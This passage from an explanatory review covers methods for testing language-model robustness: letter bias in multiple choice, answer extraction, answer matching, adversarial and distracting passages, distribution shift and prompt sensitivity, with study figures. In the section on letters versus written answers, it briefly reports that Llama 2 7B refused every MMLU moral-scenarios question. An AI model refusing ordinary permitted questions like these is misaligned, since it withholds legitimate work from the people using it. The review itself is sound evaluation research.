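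The third method, free writing, needs a parser to find the chosen option in the text. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared several parsers on answers to opinion-survey questions. String matching identified the chosen option in 55% of cases, while a small language model trained on 1,000 labelled answers identified it in 99%. A parser also needs categories for replies outside the list, such as a refusal or a claim that no option is correct. The two probability methods never record such replies because they always select one of the options.

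### Letter preference and option order

In the invented example, the model may have chosen C partly because it tends to favour that letter. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports such preferences across 20 models and three benchmarks. One experiment moved every correct answer on MMLU to the same position, and the table gives the accuracy (%) of three models.

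| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

LLaMA 30B trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo by 14 points with the answers in their original order but led by about 3 when the correct answer was always A. An ordinary test hides much of a model's preference for certain letters, because the correct answers are spread over the letters and gains on one offset losses on another. The preference can still distort a robustness test. If typing errors make a question unreadable and the model defaults to its preferred letter, its measured loss will depend on how often that letter is correct.

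Zheng and colleagues tested whether models favour certain letters or certain positions in the list. They calculated how often a model chose each of A, B, C and D when it was the correct answer, and used the standard deviation of the four rates to measure the preference. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, this was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters while leaving the texts in place only reduced it to 5.1, but removing the letters reduced it to 1.0. They concluded that the letters were a main cause, although some models still favoured certain positions without them. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, ran related tests with rare symbols in place of letters and found that the preference changed unpredictably. In their view, the evidence doesn't rule out a substantial effect of position.

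Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to treat the options fairly did not help, and neither did asking it to reason step by step. Averaging over rearranged options works, but with four options it takes at least four runs per question. Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe, needs fewer runs. It rearranges the options for a small share of the questions to estimate how much the model favours each letter, then divides the model's probability for each letter in the remaining questions by that estimate. If the model in the invented example had a prior preference of 0.4 for C and 0.2 for each other letter, B would score 0.20 / 0.2 = 1.0 and C would score 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.63, so the corrected answer would be B.

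Alzahrani and colleagues measured how these effects change the rankings of 11 models on MMLU. They reported a rescaled Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of model pairs that two rankings order alike. When they moved every correct answer to A, the share was 0.455, so the two rankings ordered more than half of the pairs differently. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 41.8% to 66.4% in that test and fell to 23.4%, below chance, when every correct answer was D. Replacing the letters with other symbols gave shares of 0.69 and 0.73. Small edits, such as ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", gave shares above 0.9.

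Yi-6B fell from third place to seventh or eighth when Alzahrani and colleagues used rare symbols or scored each option's text on its own, while Mistral 7B never moved more than two places. The researchers recommend the hybrid method described earlier, which reduced letter preference but also lowered accuracy somewhat. They add that even this method is not fully robust.

### When the letter and the written answer disagree

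Letter scoring assumes that the most probable letter is the one the model would give if it wrote its answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues tested this on six models by comparing the letter most probable as the first token with the option chosen in the written reply. On MMLU, they told the models to reply with only a single letter. Five of the results follow.

| Model | Letter and written answer differ (%) | Accuracy by first token (%) | Accuracy by written answer (%) |
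|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 65.9 | 66.3 |

The two methods gave Mistral 7B almost the same accuracy even though they disagreed on a tenth of its answers. Similar averages therefore do not prove that the letter matches the written answer on a given question.

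Refusals accounted for some of the disagreement. Llama 2 7B refused to answer any of the questions in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, probably because of its safety training, but it still got credit for correct answers under letter scoring. In the survey test, a format example in the prompt containing "Answer: C" also made C the most probable first token for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

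The disagreement matters for robustness because the two methods can give different estimates of how stable a model is. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues altered MMLU questions in several ways and measured how much the answers varied using entropy, which is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it divides its answers evenly between two. With typing errors, Llama 2 7B had an entropy of 0.63 by first token and 0.40 by written answer, while Mistral 7B had 0.32 and 0.34. Llama was therefore about twice as unstable as Mistral by first token, but only slightly more unstable by written answer. Changing the order of the options caused more variation than typing errors under either method.

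More consistent written answers aren't necessarily better. When Wang, Ma and colleagues shuffled the options of the survey questions, the entropy of Llama 2 7B's answers was 1.19 measured by first token and 0.41 measured by written answer under their loosest instruction. Refusals probably explain part of the lower figure, because the model refused up to about half of the questions and the researchers counted all refusals as the same answer.

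Both studies tested models from 2023 and early 2024, and the larger models were more likely to write the letter they had assigned the highest probability. Newer models may do so even more reliably. However, many of them reason at length before answering, and Chandak and colleagues point out that it is unclear how a score based only on probabilities could account for that reasoning.

### Removing the options

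Parsing the written reply solves the problem of the first token, but the model still sees the options. Chandak and colleagues tested how well the correct option can be identified from the options alone by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick it without seeing the question. The model scored 39% on MMLU (25% by guessing) and 41% on MMLU-Pro (10% by guessing). On the two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it scored 83%.

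A model that can find the answer from the options alone won't be affected by typing errors in the question, so a multiple-choice score may stay stable partly because the model doesn't need the question. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the trained model shows only that the options contain clues. Without the training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that sees the question may not use the clues at all.

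Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching as an alternative. The tester removes the options and lets the model write an answer, which a grader model then compares with the text of the correct option. They first tried this on the competition mathematics problems described earlier, whose answers a rule-based program can check. The table gives the chance-corrected agreement (Scott's pi) between each method and that program on Qwen2.5-7B's answers.

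| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, with a 1.7-billion-parameter grader | 0.97 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Most probable option text, without seeing the options | 0.07 |

In 85% of the cases where multiple-choice scoring was wrong, the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer itself. Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the model was often marked correct on different questions under the two methods.

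Answers in ordinary language are harder to check by rule, so Chandak and colleagues had people grade 800 written answers from four leading models on each of MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond (a subset of GPQA). They kept only the questions that both annotators considered specific enough to have one right answer without the options, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. Recent DeepSeek and Meta models, used as graders, agreed with a person about as well as a second person did, and Qwen3-4B came close. Multiple-choice scoring and graders without a reference answer agreed much less well. The annotators mainly compared answers with the reference, because the questions required expert knowledge. The result therefore shows that models can recognise an equivalent answer, but not whether the references were right.

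Removing the options also changed the rankings of 17 models. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably in the MMLU-Pro rankings, while small commercial models such as GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. Scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20% across models, and the best score was 60%. The rankings were nearly the same regardless of which of three graders did the matching.

Answer matching works for fewer questions than multiple choice. Filtering out questions that depended on their options removed more than half of them and left a larger share of science and mathematics. If a question has several different right answers, the method needs a reference list that includes them all. It also isn't suited to tasks such as summarising or translating. Chandak and colleagues didn't test it on perturbed questions or examine whether a model could fool the grader by giving a vague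 reply or several answers at once.

### The case for labels

Labels remain useful because their scoring is simple and easy to repeat. Once the tester has fixed the prompt and the extraction method, scoring requires no grader's opinion, so there is no risk that a grader treats the original and perturbed answers differently. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) used language models to write test questions from documents. They favour multiple choice for quick searches for a model's weaknesses, although they note that visible options may inflate scores.

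Chandak and colleagues recommend reporting multiple-choice results alongside answer matching for a similar reason: a model that did well only when another model graded it would arouse suspicion. They dispute the usual claim that multiple choice is cheaper. Across their 17 models, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice with written reasoning, because models wrote longer replies when they had options to compare. Labels are clearly cheaper only if the tester reads the answer from the model's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

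A robustness test with labels can therefore support only a conclusion about whether a change to the input altered the model's choice among the given options. Testers can strengthen that conclusion by rotating the options and checking a sample of written answers against the extracted letters.

### What a stable label leaves untested

A model's written answer can get worse while its chosen letter stays correct. In one MMLU-Pro example from Chandak and colleagues, DeepSeek v3 selected the correct option but gave a wrong answer when it saw the question without the options. A perturbation could have a similar effect within a single reply. A model might answer a question about submerging oneself in water by choosing B, "whirlpool bath", and explaining that such a bath holds enough water to cover a person. If the question contained typing errors, the model might still choose B but explain that a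 whirlpool bath is a deep pool in a river. The label score would be the same, although the second explanation is false.

The list of options also limits which errors a benchmark can detect. A model choosing among four options can pick a wrong one, but it can't be marked down for an invented date, an omitted warning or a confusing answer. If typos in prompts made these faults more common in the model's ordinary replies, its score on a label benchmark could still stay the same.

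## Reading-comprehension tests with misleading passages or new text sources

Some robustness tests change the text given to a model rather than the form of the question. They may add a misleading sentence to a passage or take passages from a new source, such as product reviews. Researchers built the best-known examples on SQuAD, for systems that copied answers from the passage and had little outside knowledge. Current models are trained on much of the web, so a correct answer no longer proves that a model used the passage.

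### A sentence that looks like the answer

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, developed a method called AddSent, which writes a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it works as follows:

1. A program changes key words so that the question is about something else. "ABC" becomes "NBC", and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
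2. The program takes a fake answer of the same type as the right one from a fixed list. Here it is "Central Park".
3. The program turns the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement's grammar, and three others remove any version that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

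AddSent adds a misleading sentence to the end of the passage. It tries every approved version of the sentence on each system and keeps the most harmful one, so it measures worst-case performance. A milder variant, AddOneSent, adds one approved sentence chosen at random.

Jia and Liang tested 16 published systems on 1,000 SQuAD questions. Average F1 fell from 75.4 to 46.6 when a randomly chosen misleading sentence was added to the passage, and to 36.4 with the most harmful sentence (AddSent). People's F1 fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 with a random sentence. It fell to 79.5 under AddSent, but that figure takes the worst result from up to five groups of people, so an ordinary mistake by any one group lowers the score.

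The errors suggested that the systems were matching words instead of following the text. Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a version of BiDAF correctly answered John Elway. It switched to Jeff Dean when the passage ended with an added sentence, "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." Jia and Liang examined the questions that four systems answered correctly before the change and wrongly after it. The wrong answer came from the added sentence in 96.6% of these cases, compared with 27.3% for people. They call this weakness overstability, in which a system fails to react when a change of wording alters the meaning. A system that gets an answer wrong because of a typing error has the opposite weakness, since it reacts to a change that doesn't matter.

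Training on such sentences raised BiDAF's F1 on AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4, but the retrained system scored only 39.2 when Jia and Liang used different fake answers and put the sentence at the start of the passage. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) reports training a small model to 89.9% exact match on AddSent, against 90.7% on ordinary SQuAD. As with BiDAF, a high score on AddSent doesn't show that the model can handle other misleading text.

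### New passages from news, forums and reviews

Misleading sentences are artificial, so *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) tested more than 100 SQuAD systems on ordinary passages newly collected from Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Crowdworkers wrote and answered the questions under nearly the same instructions as for SQuAD, and the passages were as long as SQuAD's, so the source of the text was the main difference.

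| Source of the new passages | Systems' average loss (F1 points) | People's loss (F1 points) | Slope of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

The people tested were the researchers themselves, who practised on 500 SQuAD questions and then answered about 1,000 from each set. Their scores fell only slightly, so it is unlikely that the Reddit and Amazon questions were much harder. Miller and colleagues also calculated that Reddit's different mix of answer types, such as names and numbers, explained only 2 to 3 of the 14 points the systems lost.

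The last column describes how new scores relate to old ones. When Miller and colleagues plotted each system's SQuAD score against its score on a new set, the points lay close to a straight line, which explained between 89% and 99% of the variation in new scores. On Amazon reviews, each extra SQuAD point went with about 1.36 extra points, so systems with higher SQuAD scores lost fewer points.

### Effective robustness

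Because better systems tend to lose less anyway, a small loss may only reflect a high starting score. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, allow for this with a measure called effective robustness:

effective robustness = actual new score − new score predicted from the old one.

Suppose the line for product reviews is

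predicted review score = 1.36 × SQuAD score − 48,

where the slope comes from Miller and colleagues and the 48 is invented for illustration. System A scores 95 on SQuAD and 81 on reviews, while system B scores 80 and 66. Both lose 14 points. The line predicts 81.2 for A and 60.8 for B, so A's effective robustness is −0.2 and B's is +5.2. System A does as well on reviews as its SQuAD score predicts, while system B does better.

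In Miller and colleagues' data, Delphi and XLNET-123 both had an exact-match score of 89.6 on SQuAD, but Delphi scored 75.7 on Amazon reviews and XLNET-123 scored 72.2. Because their SQuAD scores were equal, we can tell without fitting a trend line that Delphi's effective robustness was 3.5 points higher. Delphi's developers had trained it on six question-answering datasets instead of SQuAD alone, although many other systems with additional training data showed little or no such gain.

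Results on artificial changes are a poor substitute for tests on new text sources. Across 204 image classifiers, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial damage, such as added noise, often brought little or no robustness to natural differences in photographs. In Miller and colleagues' study, SQuAD scores predicted AddSent scores less well than they predicted scores on any of the new sources.

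### When the model already knows the answer

A model that knows when Michael Jordan returned to the NBA can give the right year whatever the passage contains. To look for questions that a model can answer from memory, test designers can remove the passage. *RECON* (2026), a test of how well AI agents use long case files, tested its 1,604 questions on three models without the files and discarded 190 (11.8%) that more than one model answered correctly.

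Fresh material reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) tests models on news events from after their training. Without internet access, models answered between 3.5% and 21.5% of the questions correctly, sometimes by reasoning from general knowledge. Recently published text can also contain old facts. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined claims that fact-checkers published in late 2025, one of which concerned a fireworks display in Scarborough that was cancelled in 2022.

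Designers can also search training text for the test items. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) cuts an item into overlapping strings of 50 characters and searches for them in a large collection of web text. It labels the item "dirty" if at least 80% of them appear there. For reading tests, it checks the passages, so a match shows that a model may have seen the passage, but not that it has seen the question and answer.

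Leaked test items can distort effective robustness. Suppose a model would score 80 on unseen SQuAD questions and 61 on reviews, almost exactly as the line above predicts. If it has memorised enough of SQuAD to score 95, the predicted review score rises to 81.2 and its effective robustness falls to −20.2, although its ability to read reviews has not changed. Leaked review questions would raise effective robustness, and Miller and colleagues' test sets have been public since 2020. Their lines also describe systems trained on SQuAD, so they are not a ready baseline for a model trained on text from all four sources.

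In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested how a model's familiarity with a passage affects its accuracy. They collected later edits of the Wikipedia passages in six benchmarks, kept those that preserved the answer, and measured how closely each resembled the article in a model's training data. Across eight open models with up to 13 billion parameters, accuracy generally fell as the passages became less familiar, while people's accuracy showed no consistent decline. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, OLMo 2 7B scored 71.1% on the most familiar passages and 12.5% on the least familiar.

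The lower figure, 12.5%, may exaggerate the difficulty of unfamiliar wording. Wu and colleagues removed the questions that each model answered correctly without the passage. The yes-or-no questions that remain are mostly ones the model gets wrong unaided. A model that ignored the passage and repeated its unaided answers would score close to zero on these, so the low figure could mean that the model often didn't use the passage.

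### When the passage contradicts what the model knows

A tester can change the facts in a passage so that a model can't answer correctly from memory. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped names in the passage, and models still gave the remembered answer 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) wrote fluent passages supporting a different answer, and models followed them 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the large difference between such results partly to the quality of the evidence.

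Some tasks require a model to use its own knowledge rather than follow the passage. *Three Regimes* also reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy on such tasks fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when plausible text contradicted that knowledge. *Task Matters* (2025) separates tasks by whether they require the model to copy from a passage, rely on it, rely on memory, or combine the passage with memory. The same answer could count as faithful reading in one task and as a robustness failure in another, so the instructions have to specify which source the model should rely on.

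In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) avoided most of the conflict by replacing real names, dates and numbers with invented ones. They took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous subjects, wrote 12 questions for each, and made ten versions of each text with different invented details. Rules kept these details consistent. For example, the injured and the dead still added up to the total number of casualties. A model could no longer answer from memory, but the questions still required the same reasoning.

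All nine models scored lower on the invented versions. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.67% to 92.30%. This 3.4-point loss raised its error rate from 4.3% to 7.7%. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the invented details, the models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points. Tighidet and colleagues scored answers by exact match first, then had a model grader recheck the rejected ones. The grader's decisions matched people's on all 200 sampled answers, so scoring errors probably don't explain the losses.

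Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to these reasoning questions gave the real-world fact instead of the invented one. Familiar names apparently helped the models work through a text in some other way, which is unclear from the experiment. Accuracy was lower with about half of the details replaced than with all of them replaced, probably because real names then appeared alongside false facts. A test that swaps only a few names may therefore measure the effects of both unfamiliar text and contradiction.

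### Irrelevant text around the question

Models that search the web or work through long files often receive text irrelevant to the question. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of added text. The table shows how each kind changed a model's raw score for the word "Berlin" after "The capital of Germany is".

| Kind of text | What the added text was | Change in score for "Berlin" |
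|---|---|---|
| Golden | A sentence giving the right answer, Berlin | +4.8 |
| Related | A sentence naming Paris as France's capital | +1.8 |
| Random | The single word "Calculator" | −0.2 |
| Irrelevant | A sentence about computers running simulations | −2.3 |
| Counterfactual | A sentence naming Munich as Germany's capital | −2.6 |

The irrelevant sentence did nearly as much harm as the false one, while the sentence about France helped, probably because it gave an example of the pattern to follow. AddSent also adds related sentences, but they lowered scores sharply, so the effect of a kind of text depends on the task. Kukreja and colleagues studied open models with at most 8 billion parameters and mostly measured next-word predictions, so these effects may differ in size for long answers from larger models.

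In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) used 11 datasets to compare the effects of adding a random document, an unrelated chat, or a distractor that a language model had written to fit the question. On MultihopRAG, whose questions require combining several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0% without additions, 81.0% with a random document and 33.0% with a distractor. The corresponding scores for gpt-oss-120b were 77.0%, 74.0% and 72.4%. Both models lost 3 points with a random document, so a test using only random documents would have missed the difference in how much the distractors affected them.

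Lee and colleagues' headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, depends on how they averaged the scores. They used the harmonic mean, which a single very low score pulls down sharply. The model with that drop, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, scored 0.8% on one tool-use test with look-alike text. The arithmetic mean of the same 11 scores gives a drop of about 45%.

Added documents can also cause a model to miss questions it would otherwise answer correctly. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, describes a test that pairs factual questions with documents that don't contain the answer. The documents lowered scores by 30% to 40% compared with no documents, and training on similar examples reduced the drop to 10%. Part of the drop may come from the four worked examples in the prompt. Their documents did contain the answers, which may have encouraged the model to look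 for an answer in the irrelevant documents too.

Questions that require several facts seem more vulnerable to distracting text than those with an answer in one place. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) surrounded the same evidence with more and more irrelevant text. Accuracy fell substantially on questions that combined several facts but stayed fairly stable when the answer was a single phrase. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), four plausible fake paragraphs lowered GPT-4's F1 on questions requiring several facts from 91.1 to 77.0.

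Irrelevant text can also make results on individual questions unstable in ways that the average hides. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before questions that had no passage. They sampled 20 answers to each question with the added text and 20 without it, and compared the success rates. In the table, "instability" is the average absolute change in success rate per question, and the last column is the average drop among the 10% of questions whose success rates fell most. Both exclude the estimated effect of random variation between samples.

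| Model and test | Accuracy without added text (%) | Average change (points) | Instability (points) | Loss in worst tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPQA | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SimpleQA | 41.8 | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

The affected questions differed from model to model, so testers can't use one list of fragile questions for all models. These models answered without a reasoning phase. Even a low level of reasoning made GPT-5.4 much more stable, though its accuracy still fell sharply on some questions. Lee and colleagues instead found that, with their distractors, accuracy fell as models reasoned longer. The two findings may be compatible, because made-up words give a model nothing to reason about, while reasoning about a look-alike document can lead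 it further from the correct answer.

### From short answers to free writing

These designs can still show whether a current model uses a passage it is given, if the answer depends on that passage. MemoReason ensures this by using invented facts. For a test with added sentences, the tester also needs evidence that people aren't misled by them, as Jia and Liang had for AddOneSent.

A test on new text can support a claim about a named source, such as product reviews, if its questions were produced the same way as the originals and people do equally well on both sets. It can't show that a model is robust to new text in general, since the systems Miller and colleagues tested lost 3.8 points on one source and 17.4 on another. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) adapts the idea to models that generate text. It compares the prompts used to train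 a model with those that people later send, using 81 models and 57,600 test prompts.

Neither kind of reading test supports a general claim about free writing, because both score one short answer per question. When a system copied "Jeff Dean", Jia and Liang could see which sentence had misled it. A current model might reply that the quarterback was "either John Elway or Jeff Dean", and the containment rule would accept this. In an open task, it may be unclear whether the added sentence should affect the response. A good summary of the altered Super Bowl passage, for example, could mention Jeff Dean.

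## Rewording and typing errors on benchmarks with known answers

If a question has a known answer, rewording it or adding a typing error should leave that answer unchanged, so any loss of accuracy seems to come from the model. Researchers still disagree about how sensitive models are to such changes. Some report swings of tens of points, while others find that most of the variation disappears with a better scorer. Some studies also compare average scores, while others look for instability on individual items.

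The best-known early result on prompt layout comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), who varied formatting choices such as capital letters, spacing and separators in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 points between formats, though the average difference across more than 50 tasks was about 10 points. The sensitivity remained with larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so a comparison of two models under one arbitrary format could favour either.

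Rewording had similar effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Mizrahi and colleagues in which paraphrasing changed both the scores and the ranking of 20 models. It also cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat as evidence that sensitivity does not vanish with scale. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 50 open models and found that larger ones were less sensitive. However, they measured how parts of the input combine inside the model, and these combinations could change sharply even when the output stayed the same.

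### The same prompts with a better scorer

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of this sensitivity comes from the scorer. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The templates changed the instruction, the option labels and the requested form of the answer, but not the question. In one template, the model must reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]", while another numbers the options and ends with "Response:".

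On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, Hua and colleagues compared log-likelihood scoring with grading by Gemini 2.0 Flash, which checked each written answer against the reference. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points with log-likelihood scoring and 0.5 points with the grader. A likely reason is that a template asking for a full sentence makes "I" the most probable first word instead of an option label.

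The table shows how similar the model rankings were across templates, measured by the average Spearman correlation, which has the same range as Kendall's tau.

| Benchmark | Models | Log-likelihood or rule-based scoring | Model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

With four models, swapping two adjacent ones in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. An average of 0.50 on GPQA-Diamond therefore means that the ranking depended considerably on the grader. Adding three commercial models raised the average to 0.90, probably because they were clearly stronger than the four small open models and ranked above them whichever grader was used.

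On MATH, a set of competition problems, a program scored answers by simplifying expressions and checking whether they were mathematically equivalent. Its results were as stable as the language-model grader's, so one isn't needed for grading where a rule can recognise every correct form of an answer. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the grader made little difference on ARC-Challenge, although graders can themselves be sensitive to wording.

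Hua and colleagues found the same pattern in older models. With the grader, Llama-2-7B-Chat's standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. They conclude that the variation was largely a scoring artefact. But they did not repeat Sclar and colleagues' experiment, so it is unclear how much of the 76-point difference came from the scorer.

To check the grader, three students marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, with one model per benchmark. On 73% of the questions, the model's answers were either all right or all wrong. The share was lowest on GPQA-Diamond, at 52%, and highest on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, at 88%. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates have minimal impact. But correctness changed on 27% of the questions even when people did the marking. Not all of these changes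 were due to wording, because the MATH templates also came with different worked examples. The measure is also strict, since one wrong answer out of 12 is enough to count a question as unstable.

### Four questions in four wordings

An invented example shows how average accuracy relates to item-level instability. A model answers four questions, each worded four ways, and 1 marks a correct answer.

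| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Question B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Question C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Question D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% | 75% | 25% | 56% |

A benchmark that used only the first wording would give an accuracy of 75%, but the average over all wordings is 56%. The model answers 25% of the questions correctly under every wording and 75% correctly under at least one. Only questions B and C get both right and wrong answers, depending on the wording.

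The October 2026 version of *Brittlebench* separates instability from difficulty by splitting the variance of the answers. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

Var(Y) = variance between the questions' averages + average variance within a question.

The first part is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The second is large when the same question is right under one wording and wrong under another. For the table above, the calculation goes as follows:

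1. The model gives 9 right answers out of 16, so the total variance is 9/16 × 7/16 = 63/256.
2. The variance within a question is its share of right answers times its share of wrong ones. This gives 0 for A, 3/16 for B, 1/4 for C and 0 for D, with an average of 28/256.
3. The share of the variance due to wording is 28/63, or 4/9.

Hua and colleagues' standard deviation is calculated from the bottom row instead, where accuracies of 75%, 50%, 75% and 25% give about 21 points. Suppose the model had answered question C correctly under wordings 1 and 4 instead of 1 and 3. The accuracies would then be 75%, 50%, 50% and 50%, and the standard deviation would fall to about 11 points, even though every question would be as unstable as before.

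On a large benchmark, changes in the correctness of individual answers largely cancel out. If 300 questions out of 1,000 are unstable, and each has an independent 50% chance of being right under any given wording, the standard deviation of the overall accuracy is about 0.9 percentage points. Hua and colleagues' results for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge fit this pattern. The model's accuracy varied by only half a point across templates, but its correctness changed on 14% of the questions that people marked.

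### Typing errors, padding and added text

Hua and colleagues changed the instructions around a question, and *Brittlebench* also changes the question itself. Its word-level changes include typing errors, missing function words, extra spaces, and split or merged words. Padding adds five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks to each end of the prompt. Other changes paraphrase the question or add context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase.

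The table gives the average loss of accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks, in points, for the most harmful change in each group.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

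GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its losses may be larger than they would be in normal use. The results also don't establish that it is more sensitive than Claude Opus 4.5. Resampling the six benchmarks gave overlapping 95% intervals for the word-level loss, 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5 and 4.2 to 10.1 for Claude. The typing errors were severe, with each word having a 50% chance of being altered by default, so the resulting losses are a poor guide to the effect of an occasional typo.

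The paraphrases did little harm to most models' performance. *Brittlebench* suggests that models may be robust to paraphrasing, or that the language model that wrote the paraphrases may have made the questions easier to follow by using more standard language.

Some of the losses may come from scoring, because the models had to put a letter inside a marked answer field and a program read only that field. A separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 excluded every question for which a program could not extract an answer. There, typing errors, missing function words and extra spaces lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on average, compared with 5.1 points in the main results. The two analyses may also have weighted the benchmarks differently, so failed extraction is only a possible explanation. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced the loss only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

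Changes to the prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance in answers for most of the open models, and more than a quarter for the commercial models. These shares are upper limits because each model answered each version of a question only once, so any random variation between runs counts as sensitivity to the prompt. Harsher changes would also raise the share, so it isn't a fixed property of a model.

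Wording can account for a high share of the variance even when a model gives few wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 96 of 100 questions correctly under all four wordings, and the other four questions correctly under three of them. Its average accuracy is 99%, yet wording accounts for 76% of the variance, because the questions barely differ in difficulty.

More than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA came from changes to the prompt. *Brittlebench* attributes this to saturation, meaning that many models are now about equally competent on these benchmarks and differ mainly in how well they tolerate surface changes. Guessing could also explain the GPQA result. If a model made a new guess for each wording, all questions would have the same expected accuracy, and nearly all of the variance would appear to come from the prompt.

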